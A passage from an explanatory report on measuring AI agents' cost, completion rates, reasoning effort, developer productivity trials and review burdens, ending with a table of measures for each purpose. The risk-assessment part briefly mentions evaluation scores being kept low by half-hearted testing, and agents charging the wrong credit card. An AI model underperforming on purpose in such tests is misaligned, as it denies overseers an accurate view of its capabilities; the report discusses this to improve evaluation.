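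An agent can be on the curve and still complete too few tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it most often, for seven of the nine benchmarks, largely because it cost so little. A company that needs 80% of its tasks completed should rule out every agent below 80% and then look for the cheapest of the rest.

The researchers also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21. The abstract describes this as a reduction in the majority of runs, but the 21 include ties, and chance would give about 18 if effort made no difference. The result is better evidence that extra reasoning didn't reliably help than that it did harm. High effort for the Claude models also meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Patwardhan and colleagues found that o3 and GPT-5 did better on GDPval with more effort, and Aggarwal and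 colleagues found that it helped Gemini 3.8 Flash on hard desktop tasks but not on easier ones. A company should therefore test the settings on its own tasks before paying for the highest one.

Costs in dollars can quickly go out of date. The price of o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. Reporting tokens as well as dollars lets readers recalculate the cost when prices change. The choice of unit can also change which models are on the curve. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it for three of eight benchmarks by tokens but for only one by dollars. Newer agents move the curve too. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, Opus 4.1 completed 51.1% of tasks for $412. Opus 4.5 with a different harness later completed 77.8% for $87, or 95.5% after manual grading. Princeton University has since stopped adding new models to the leaderboard to concentrate on reliability.

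Completion rate and cost together still leave out a lot. Kapoor and colleagues point out that declining to answer gets the same zero as leaking a user's credit card details. In the run logs, they found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also warn that their timing data may not reflect real use, because they ran hundreds of machines in parallel and providers limit simultaneous requests.

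### What measured work shows

The 60 minutes in the example and the 404 minutes in GDPval are estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. A randomised trial can measure this directly. In METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them faster, overestimating the time savings by about 40 percentage points.

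That result is out of date, because the tools date from the first half of 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt, begun in August 2025, to repeat the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

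METR believes the real time savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would have taken 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks removes the largest savings from the data. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part.

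The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to account for the missing tasks and developers by assigning them deliberately high time savings. This gave an overall speed-up of 20%, which the paper presents as a way to explore the selection effects, not as a best guess. The result suggests that selection could hide a considerable speed-up, but nobody can calculate the true figure from tasks that developers never submitted.

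Agents also made the time records less reliable, because developers worked on other things while they waited. If a developer supervises three tasks at once and finishes all of them after 90 minutes, recording 90 minutes for each gives a total of 270 minutes, although the developer worked for only 90, an average of 30 per task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this type of trial "now unreliable".

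A newer design avoids several of these problems by giving everyone the same task and an AI model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Active time excludes waiting, and nobody had to work without AI. But the pilot covers only one task, and because it compares two models, it can't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

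Surveys are cheaper to run but depend on people's own estimates. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A dashboard that takes ten minutes instead of a day counts as a large gain in speed, even if the project hardly needed it. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and the earlier trial gives reason to doubt even the lower figures.

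Company data suggest that time saved on writing code can end up being spent on review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more code changes for review. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of the code back for revision.

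This is the same limit as in GDPval, where faster models could not shorten the 109 minutes of review. The firms weren't part of a randomised trial, so the estimate assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in the same way. But the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites records from 22,000 developers that point in the same direction. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than individual output. A company that measures only how much its agents produce would miss these increases.

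### Choosing measures for a purpose

Someone comparing models needs to use the same tasks, harness and number of attempts for each. Costs from real use, such as those Arena publishes, also help.

When assessing risk, the most an agent can do matters more than its average performance. An attacker may need only one success, so pass@k with generous limits is more informative than the success rate on a first attempt. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it relied mainly on long, difficult tasks to judge whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research. A developer may prefer a low score on such a test, so evaluators should check whether more time, more attempts or better tools would raise it.

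A company deciding whether to deploy an agent should measure the total human time spent on its own tasks, including those that people have to redo. Once the agent is in use, the company can track interventions over time, but only for similar tasks under the same permissions. Careless supervision makes both measures look better, so each must be reported with the number of mistakes people overlook.

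| Purpose | Main measures | Companion number | Gaming it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | Completion rate on the first attempt | Cost and time per run, including failures | Buying a higher score with more computing |
| Assessing risk: what the agent could do | Pass@k and time horizon | Score with a larger budget and better tools | Keeping the score low by testing half-heartedly |
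| Assessing risk: what it might do unasked | Share of runs with a serious harmful action | Number of runs checked, and share of planted violations found | Finding nothing because nobody looked closely |
| Deciding on deployment | Total human time per task, and pass^k for recurring tasks | Share of accepted results that a second reviewer finds wrong | Saving time by skimming the review |
| Monitoring a product | Interventions per task, by difficulty | Share of planted errors that people catch | Lowering the count by paying less attention |
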